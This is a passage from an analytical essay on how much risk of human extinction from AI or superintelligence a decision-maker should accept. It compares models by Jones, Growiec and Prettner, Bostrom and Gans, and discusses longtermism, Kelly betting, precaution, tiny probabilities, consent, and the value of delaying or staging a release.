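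The gap between these results and Jones's comes mostly from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner derive this value by setting utility to zero at subsistence, the least a person can live on, rather than from what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount, so with a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with Jones's value of 6 years of consumption and changes nothing else.

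| Curvature | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner's planner | Risk accepted if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

People don't behave as if a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, so the lowest figures depend mostly on where Growiec and Prettner set the subsistence level. If people consumed 100 times that level, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 would accept about a 6% risk of extinction.

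Jones's calibration has a problem at low levels of consumption. With a curvature (γ) of 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that life below that level is not worth living. Many people live on less and want to go on living. But curvature matters under either calibration. With AI growth of 30%, a 20% risk of extinction is acceptable under log utility and unacceptable with a curvature of 1.5 or more.

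A planner can also spend money to lower the risk before deciding whether to accept it. In his slides, Jones notes that someone who values her life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. He simulates extinction risks of 0% to 2% with wide uncertainty about whether spending would help. The best amount to spend averages 8% of GDP but is zero in a third of the simulations. He gives no weight to future generations in these figures. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends too little on making AI safe.

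### Living for 1,400 years

If longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes can, very long lives might justify a lot of risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as others have, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

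His first model compares releasing superintelligence immediately with never releasing it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the release kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

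(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a new technology would either extend that to about 1,400 years or kill everyone immediately. Releasing it would raise their life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the risk would have to be below a third.

The general formula uses annual death rates and the quality of life. With a constant death rate m, people live for 1/m more years on average. If each year has quality q, those years are worth q/m. Write m0 and q0 for life without superintelligence, and m1 and q1 for life after a successful release. The release is better when (1 - x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, or

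x < 1 - (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The first two columns of percentages come from this formula. The last column adds a 3% annual discount rate, which Bostrom uses in later models, to both death rates.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice the quality | Same quality, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98.6% | 44% |

Discounting more than halves the highest break-even probability, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. Curvature lowers it too. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This suggests that additional years are worth less to someone who already expects many. He takes a curvature of 0.26 for years of life from research in health economics. If lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years are guaranteed and there is no discounting,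 this curvature lowers the break-even probability from 97% to 93%. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%.

### Objections to the 97% threshold

Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance that medicine will achieve the same 1,400 years, the average remaining life without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 176, and the break-even probability of extinction falls to 87%. With a 50% chance, the break-even probability falls to 49%. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much later release, but he thinks such treatments are more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

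Another objection concerns Bostrom's footnote saying that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that, under the model, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be an improvement. Out of 8 billion people, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, slightly more than the 320 billion that everyone now has in total. Hardly anyone would accept this trade. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble even worse than this trade, because the 240 million could have descendants, while extinction would leave nobody.

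Bostrom presents the model as a test of whether a release raises life expectancy, and he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. One can also argue that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a risky technology, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. These are reasonable replies, but accepting them means that the decision can't be based on life expectancy alone. Jones's model has the same problem, because its planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify lower break-even probabilities.

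In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom calculates how much well-being people would get but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom's model contains no evidence against it.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. A supporter of release could reply that holding back also imposes a choice on others, because some people who would have accepted the risk will die waiting.

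People's interests differ depending on how long they have left to live. If success would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would break even at a 67% risk of extinction, and a person with 60 years left at 25%. The people who decide may not be typical of either group. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they are exceptionally willing to take such risks.

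Häggström worries that policymakers will use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to justify rushing, while Bostrom can answer critics by saying he was only exploring one perspective. A participant in the paper's LessWrong discussion raised a similar concern. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is correct, or endorse it all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

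### Counting people who are not yet born

Including future generations can lower Bostrom's 97% to almost nothing. Suppose that humanity would survive for a certain time without superintelligence, with 10 billion people alive at any moment, and that a successful release would help only those alive today. Write F for the total years of life that future people would have. The release then does good on average if

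(1 - x) × (11.2 trillion + F) > 320 billion + F

where 11.2 trillion is 1,400 years for each of 8 billion people and 320 billion is 40 years for each of them.

| How long future people would exist | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| not counted | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 51% |
| 10,000 years | 9.8% |
| 1 million years | 0.11% |
| 1 billion years | 0.0001% |

People who give full weight to these future lives are often called longtermists. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* is a well-known defence of their view, which Bostrom's earlier work helped to found. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives, which implies at least 10^16 future lives. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he has left analysis of the longtermist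 perspective for future work, which "might never get done".

The opposite view is that nobody is harmed by never coming into existence, so only people who exist now or will exist anyway can lose from extinction. Discounting is a compromise that counts future people but gives them less weight the later they live. With a 3% discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain human extinction 196 years after AI took over in return for 30% growth until then. A year that far away counts for only about 0.3% of a present year. With no discounting, the planner would reject extinction at any date, because endless survival would be infinitely valuable.

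The table above assumes that future people gain nothing from the release. If they gain as much as people alive today, their number cancels out of the calculation, as it did for the collider whose benefits reached everyone. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who doesn't discount the future should then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for the longer lives.

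Lower discounting can raise or lower the break-even probability of extinction. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it lowers the probability from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality, since many more generations would benefit from longer lives.

As with the collider, these high figures apply only if the choice is now or never, because people in the distant future would lose very little if we waited for a safer release. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait.

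Superintelligence might also protect future people from other dangers, such as engineered viruses. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving in the long run without superintelligence and a 95% chance after a successful release. Someone who cares only about long-run survival should then accept a risk of up to about 16% that the release itself causes extinction, because 0.84 × 0.95 is about 0.80. Binder (2021) weighs the two kinds of danger this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The same model suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A developer's willingness to risk her own life is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low enough for everyone else.

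## Reasons to depart from expected value

Someone can accept that the size of an effect matters but deny that averaging is the right way to count it. Averaging usually works, but it ignores whether anyone could recover from a loss and who would bear it, and an extremely unlikely outcome can dominate the result.

### Many small gambles

In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) describe a coin toss that pays $1,100 on heads and costs $1,000 on tails. The bet gains $50 on average, but most people would refuse it. They think refusing is usually a mistake. A person makes thousands of risky choices in her life, and if she accepts every small gamble with a positive average, her gains will very probably outweigh her losses.

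| Number of tosses | Average gain | Chance of losing money overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% |
| 100 | $5,000 | 31% |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | about 1 in a million |

A better gamble becomes safe sooner. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a toss that paid $200 or cost $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred of them. A hundred such tosses gain $5,000 on average and lose money only about 1 time in 2,300. (Rabin and Bazerman give 1 in 700, which is too high for these stakes.)

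People who judge each gamble by how it feels can end up worse off whatever happens. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 84% of participants preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The two unpopular choices give a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250, which is $10 better in both cases.

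This argument for averaging holds only if the gambles are largely independent and no single loss is too big for later gains to make up for. Rabin and Bazerman themselves approve of liability insurance for drivers, even though it costs more than it pays out on average, because a serious crash could otherwise change the rest of a person's life. A company that ships thousands of small software changes meets both conditions, but a laboratory that releases a contagious virus does not. A hundred releases that rely on the same flawed safety test aren't independent, because they may all fail together.

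### Betting everything

Kelly betting is a rule for how much to stake on a favourable gamble that comes round again and again. Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet any share of her money each day on a coin that she calls correctly 75% of the time. If she stakes a share f, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 - f. When she wins with probability p, the long-run growth of her wealth depends on

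g = p × log(1 + f) + (1 - p) × log(1 - f)

This is highest when p/(1 + f) = (1 - p)/(1 - f), which gives f = 2p - 1. For the 75% coin, she should bet half her money each time.

| Share staked each time | Average wealth after 20 bets | Median wealth after 20 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,650 | $2,470 |
| 50% | $86,700 | $13,700 |
| 75% | $584,000 | $4,320 |
| 90% | $1.7 million | $152 |
| 100% | $3.3 million | $0 |

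The average outcome keeps rising as she stakes a larger share of her money, but the median peaks at a 50% stake and then falls sharply. If she stakes everything each time, she has a 0.3% chance of winning 20 times in a row and ending with about $1 billion, and otherwise she ends with nothing. That 0.3% chance accounts for the whole average of $3.3 million.

The blogger Scott Alexander has applied this reasoning to civilisation, in a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were sure they were saving the world, but they made nuclear power more expensive, which increased the use of fossil fuels and worsened climate change. Aaronson thinks about their example when people ask him whether language models should exist.

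Alexander agrees about nuclear power, and he notes that society mostly recovered from the technologies that went badly, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything on one bet, which a gambler should never do, even when the bet is excellent. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, some would die in accidents and everyone else would live in safety and abundance. If they tried ten like AI with the same odds, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone would be dead.

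Aaronson would accept a risk of existential catastrophe of perhaps 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He gave a separate estimate a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Comparing only the probabilities is reasonable if the two outcomes are equally large, which they are only if "saving humanity" means preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened.

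### What Kelly betting doesn't show

The Kelly rule maximises long-run growth, but that doesn't show that expected value is the wrong guide to a single choice. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time, because by her own standards the small chance of a billion dollars makes up for almost certain poverty. The Kelly stake is best for a gambler with logarithmic utility, so the rule is a special case of maximising expected utility.

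Log utility falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so someone who followed the Kelly rule strictly would refuse any chance of losing everything, however small. Alexander would not refuse every such risk. He notes that even the first vaccination carried some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he would find a world that never attempted AI depressing. But if some risk of ruin is acceptable, the Kelly rule can't determine how much, and whoever decides on a release has to go back to comparing the sizes of the gain and loss.

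The example of ten technologies doesn't distinguish the two approaches either. Someone who maximises expected value would refuse even one gamble with a 50% chance of extinction, unless success made the future more than twice as valuable. If each technology had a 1% risk of extinction, the risk from all ten would be about 9.6%, and whether that was worth it would depend on the benefits.

A gambler can also keep her money by walking out of the casino, but a civilisation that declines a technology still faces other dangers. If both releasing and refusing carry some chance of losing everything, log utility assigns minus infinity to both and can't rank them. Alexander's argument is most useful as a reminder that extinction also removes every later opportunity, which an expected-value calculation can include in the loss.

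### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject cost-benefit analysis for actions that might cause ruin. Under their version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take such an action until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the people who propose it must supply the evidence. They apply the principle only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity, and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local.

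One argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate with repeated use, as in the earlier examples, until ruin is almost certain. Another is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit.

On this view, nuclear power is acceptable in small quantities because even a serious accident affects a limited area and engineers have studied the risks for decades. Genetically modified crops are unacceptable because they can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues reject the comparison between genetic modification and traditional breeding, because a harmful variety bred traditionally tends to die out locally before spreading everywhere. They add that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty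 makes extreme harm more likely.

The argument from accumulation applies to a policy of taking such risks indefinitely, not to a single experiment with a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin. Even an endless series of experiments needn't end in ruin if people learn from experience. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each experiment, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 5,000.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss would forbid anything with the slightest chance of it. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as natural variations of the kind the Earth has survived for billions of years. But any probability above zero, however small, still gives an infinite expected loss. Someone therefore has to judge beforehand which dangers are probable enough to count.

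Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both create risks to health and the environment, so the principle forbids both, along with everything in between. In an earlier article for the Cato Institute, he explains that the strong version reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

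Sunstein objects that a precautionary principle can forbid every option, including inaction. Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to ruin, so they can answer him when only one option could cause it, but they have no answer when both could. Suppose a fungus threatened most of the world's staple crops, and only a genetically modified variety could resist it. Planting the new variety and refusing to plant it would both put the global food supply at risk. A planner could choose the option less likely to cause ruin, but she would have to estimate the probabilities. If she gave absolute priority to minimizing the chance of ruin, she would also have to give up a cure for cancer to reduce that chance by one in a trillion.

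### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

A finitely good or bad outcome can dominate an expected value even if it is very unlikely. A one in a trillion chance of saving 10^16 lives saves 10,000 lives on average, so it has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 people for certain. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses Pascal's mugging, a well-known example in which a stranger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to pay back $1 billion tomorrow. Under the expected-value rule, anyone who thinks there is more than a one in a billion chance that he will pay should hand over the wallet.

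Rules that don't recommend this are also unattractive, as Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with 99.9% probability, then for one that gives 100 years with about 99.8% probability. Each further exchange also multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Every exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and its owner dies almost immediately.

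They prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless. However good a certain gain is, and however small a probability is, there is some finite gain so large that this tiny chance of it is better than the certain gain.
- It is timid. For some gains, even a slight fall in the probability is too high a price for any finite increase in the gain, however large.
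- It is intransitive. It can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

If a theory isn't timid, some larger gain always makes up for a slightly lower probability. Repeating the exchange enough times makes the probability as small as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

Maximizing expected value is reckless when there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. A limit makes it timid, as in Jones's model when utility can never exceed 7. Timidity also has strange results, since helping a billion poor people here would hardly matter if happy lives in distant galaxies had already brought the world close to the maximum possible value.

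Release decisions more often involve a tiny chance of an enormous harm. A reckless planner would choose 1,000 years of certain suffering over a one in a trillion chance of suffering that lasts long enough. A timid planner thinks there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If she thinks ten trillion people suffering for a year is already very close to that limit, she might accept a 50% chance that 10^80 people suffer instead, in exchange for one person getting a second enjoyable day if only ten trillion suffer. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend for harms than for benefits.

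A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite benefit. A person who isn't sure which theory is right may take the expected value across theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she does, and gives a reckless theory any weight, she must be reckless herself.

### Rounding down to zero

The simplest way to avoid recklessness is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But which outcomes are ignored then depends on how finely one divides them. A promise of about one year of life can be described as one certain outcome or as a trillion possible lengths of time, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas suggest instead discounting an extreme outcome when the total probability of outcomes at least as good, or at least as bad, is below the threshold. This solves the problem of dividing outcomes but keeps the sharp threshold. A year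 of suffering for 10^80 people, at a probability just below the threshold, would count for less than an hour of suffering for one person at a probability just above it.

Nobody has a good way to choose the threshold below which to ignore probabilities. Suppose a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite. The philosopher Bradley Monton would pay $50 to play this game, which implies that he ignores probabilities below about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Someone who ignored only probabilities below 1 in 10^30 would value the game at $99.

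Ignoring small contributions can also lead to disaster. Suppose an asteroid will destroy the Earth unless at least one of a billion missiles hits it, and each missile has an independent one in a billion chance. Firing them all gives a 63% chance of survival. But if everybody ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody thinks a missile is worth its cost, so nobody fires one and everyone dies.

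Rethink Priorities defends rounding very small probabilities down to zero as a response to poor evidence. Someone using a ruler marked only in centimetres can't distinguish a board of 10.4 cm from one of 10.6 cm. Similarly, a developer may be unable to tell whether a technology's chance of killing everyone is zero or one in a billion. On this view, she may treat the probability as zero without ignoring a known risk, because her evidence is too coarse to show whether there is any risk.

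It isn't obvious why a decision-maker should round a tiny risk down to zero instead of choosing another number that fits the evidence. If the risk could be anything up to 1 in 900 million, the highest estimate implies about nine expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Rethink Priorities accepts that a similar case, a missile with an unknown but tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, casts the most doubt on rounding down. Its best answer is that people should use a higher estimate when underestimating the probability would be much worse than overestimating it. Rounding down makes more sense when every option carries equally speculative dangers, such as terrorists stealing the missile and using it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

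The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a rule for when small probabilities may be ignored that doesn't set a fixed threshold. It relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose one option adds 1 unit of value for certain and another has a 1% chance of adding 1,000. Neither dominates, because the first is more likely to reach 1 and the second is more likely to reach 1,000. But the total value of the world also depends on many things the choice doesn't affect. If this background value is uncertain by about 1,000 units in either direction, and its distribution has long enough tails, the gamble makes every level of total value more likely. Tarsney would then require the gamble. He would permit ignoring a small probability only when the background uncertainty is too small for the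 option with the higher expected value to dominate.

He thinks there is probably enough background uncertainty to require reducing extinction risk whenever doing so maximises expected value, but he calls this conclusion borderline. It also depends on the background uncertainty being independent of the choice. Extinction would destroy most of the future value on Earth, so much of the independent uncertainty would have to come from elsewhere in the universe.

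### Which releases have tiny probabilities

Rounding probabilities below 1 in 10 million down to zero would eliminate the Dar group's risk bound of 2 in 100 million for the RHIC particle collider, and with it the 120 expected deaths that Kent found unacceptable. Monton's lower threshold would leave that bound in place but make Kent's strictest limit, 10^-22 per year, irrelevant. In the dispute over altered flu viruses, rounding down might eliminate Fouchier's figure of one pandemic in 33 billion years, but it couldn't plausibly eliminate Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of 0.01% to 0.1% a year.

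For AI, Aaronson's estimate was about 2%, and the median answers in the surveys of AI researchers were 5% and 10%. People ordinarily insure against risks of this size, and all the thresholds above are far below these estimates. Someone who thinks the estimates are far too high should argue for a lower probability, since a theory of tiny probabilities doesn't apply to risks this large.

A single release might add only one in a billion to a total risk of several per cent. But if many developers each add a similar amount, ignoring each addition would repeat the mistake with the missiles.

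### Consent to risk

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide a conflict between those who benefit and those who lose. In the earlier example of a technology that would either add 20 years to everyone's life or kill everyone, suppose that half the population has 10 years left and the other half has 60. With a 35% risk of extinction, the older half gains 9.5 years per person on average and the younger half loses 8. The total is positive, but the younger people could reasonably complain that the releaser had gambled with their lives for someone else's benefit.

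Expected value also leaves out how a harm comes about. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors systematically prefer the first.

Two treatments with the same expected outcome can cause different amounts of harm. By one count, the second treatment is more harmful because it kills some patients who would have recovered without it, about 10% of the total, while the first kills nobody. Beckers and colleagues also count patients who die after one treatment when the other would have saved them, and find that the first harms 16% of patients and the second 20%.

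How a harm is spread also matters. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. People would judge them very differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. They would also object more to a policy that was certain to harm one particular person than to one that gave everyone an equal small chance of the same harm.

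A rule that nobody may impose a risk without consent would forbid almost everything, including driving, which endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to it. People can accept this risk because most of them also benefit from cars, so each person may be better off on average under a rule that lets everyone drive carefully. By the same reasoning, releasing a technology without explicit consent might be fair if it improves each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, as a vaccine with rare side effects can.

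The 35% gamble fails this test because the younger half loses on average. A release can also fail if people value its benefits differently. A developer who expects higher incomes to make life much better can't assume that everyone else would accept the same risk of death to get them.

Aaronson answers the question of who gave AI companies the right to release language models by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity and cars. He also asks what right anyone has to take the new technology away. The precedents show that societies have seldom asked for consent, but not that consent was unnecessary. Earlier generations could also see the damage from cars and change the rules, which nobody could do after an extinction.

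Withholding a technology can also lead to deaths, but someone who thinks that killing is worse than failing to save won't see this as morally equivalent to causing deaths by releasing it. She still has to consider the size of a risk, because a right never to face any risk from other people would forbid a collider with a one in a trillion chance of disaster. She therefore has to say how likely and how severe a harm must be before exposing people to it requires their permission.

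## Waiting, learning and releasing in stages

Releasing a technology with positive expected value can still be a mistake if nobody can undo the release and the developer could learn more by waiting. If she can release it later, she should compare the expected value of releasing now with that of waiting, not just with zero.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 80 if it is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. A fifth of either effect would come in the first year, so waiting a year reduces the possible gain to 8 and the possible loss to 64.

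| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 80 | +1 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 0.9 × 8 - 0.1 × 64 | +0.8 |
| Wait a year, learn which case holds, release only if safe | 0.9 × 8 | +7.2 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting is worth seven times as much as releasing now if the developer will learn in the meantime whether the technology is safe. Waiting reduces the expected benefits by 1.8 and the expected harm by 8.

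The year's research needn't be very informative to justify the delay. If it has a probability s of revealing a danger that exists, and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 0.8 + 6.4s. This is more than 1 if s is above about 3%, so a test that catches a dangerous technology one time in thirty is enough.

The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

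*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure option value. The first is the value of learning for someone who will wait anyway, which is 7.2 - 0.8 = 6.4 in the example. The second is the net value of waiting instead of releasing now, which is 7.2 - 1 = 6.2. The second should decide the release because it includes the loss from delay.

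### When waiting teaches nothing

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, the argument for delay fails, because waiting is worth 0.8 and releasing now is worth 1.

It also fails if the developer can withdraw the technology. Suppose she releases it now, sees after a year whether it is dangerous, and withdraws it if so. The harm is then limited to the first year's 16, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 16 = 7.4, slightly better than the 7.2 from waiting.

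A staged release can provide information from use while limiting the harm. If the developer first releases the technology irreversibly to 5% of users, and this is enough to show whether it is dangerous, the expected value is

0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 8) - 0.1 × (0.05 × 80) = 6.89

This is nearly as good as learning without any release. But the calculation assumes that 5% of the users would cause 5% of the harm. If the technology were a contagious virus, the first stage could cause the entire loss of 80, and the expected value would fall to -0.71. A small trial may also miss a danger that appears only with millions of users.

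### Economic models of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology has a hidden danger, which would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. If no disaster occurs, the probability that the danger exists falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

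If the disaster happens, each sector using the new technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. In sectors that can't, the technology does damage worth one to five times its output. A planner should therefore begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as her confidence grows. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the new one when the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%.

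The size of the harm determines whether rapid progress in a technology should speed up its adoption or slow it down. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth also means larger losses for a sector that can't switch back. In the most dangerous sector, the loss is about 290 times the sector's annual output with 2.6% growth and 2,000 times with 3.8%. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. Both effects are reasons to adopt the technology more slowly, but if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

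The delays are long partly because, in the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. By the model's formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one. Private companies would adopt sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record.

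In their model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm becomes visible only through use. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the share of potential users who have the technology.

The table shows how likely harm can be before a planner should limit the release. It assumes that the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, also does damage of 5. The thresholds come from solving Gans's equations directly, because some of those printed in his January 2024 draft contain algebraic errors.

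| Situation | Release to everyone | Release to some people first | Release to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | below 20% | never | above 20% |
| Learning from use, release reversible | below 33% | never | above 33% |
| Learning from use, release irreversible | below 11% | 11% to 23% | above 23% |

A planner who can withdraw the technology should accept more risk than she would without learning, because she can use what she learns in the first period to decide whether to continue. If she can't withdraw it, the effect of learning depends on how likely she thinks harm is at the start. At a 15% probability of harm, the chance to learn lowers the share of users she should start with from 100% to about 70%. At 22%, it raises that share from zero to about 44%.

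How people learn about a harm probably depends on the kind of harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a drug is toxic or whether a model gives instructions for a weapon. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but has broader effects on people's behaviour after its release. The need to test beforehand is a good reason to delay a technology whose main danger would show up in a test, but a weaker reason to delay one whose main danger comes from how society adapts to it.

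*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) considers two rival technologies that may each turn out to be harmful. Suppose that every research advance adds 10 to a technology's benefit and that the harm, if any, is 15. A harmful technology is then worth -5 after one advance, so people should abandon it, but +5 after two, so they should keep it. Society can therefore prepare for possible harm either by developing the alternative or by improving the leading technology until its benefit exceeds that harm.

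Gans concludes that holding companies liable for harm after it happens is often better than restricting a technology beforehand, because companies then take the possible harm into account but can still respond to what they learn. Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction.

### How long to wait for a safer AI

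Bostrom's 97% threshold applies only if the choice is now or never. His other models allow people to wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year without superintelligence, so some people would die during the wait.

Write P for the current probability that a release would kill everyone, and k for the rate at which safety research reduces it. As before, m0 and m1 are the annual death rates without superintelligence (1/40) and after a successful release (1/1,400). In the basic version of the model, people should keep waiting as long as

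k × P > m0 × (1 - P) - m1

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the research removes more risk than the delay loses in benefits. That loss is roughly the share of people who die during the year multiplied by the chance that a release would have saved them. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, waiting a year removes 5 percentage points of risk and loses about 1.2 percentage points of benefit. When the risk has fallen to 19%, the gain and the loss are equal and waiting should stop.

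The table shows the best delay for two starting risks. The 5% row uses the same formula for a rate not in Bostrom's own table.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Delay if the risk starts at 50% | Remaining risk at release | Delay if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | none |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
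| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 1 year | 0.5% | 9.5 months |

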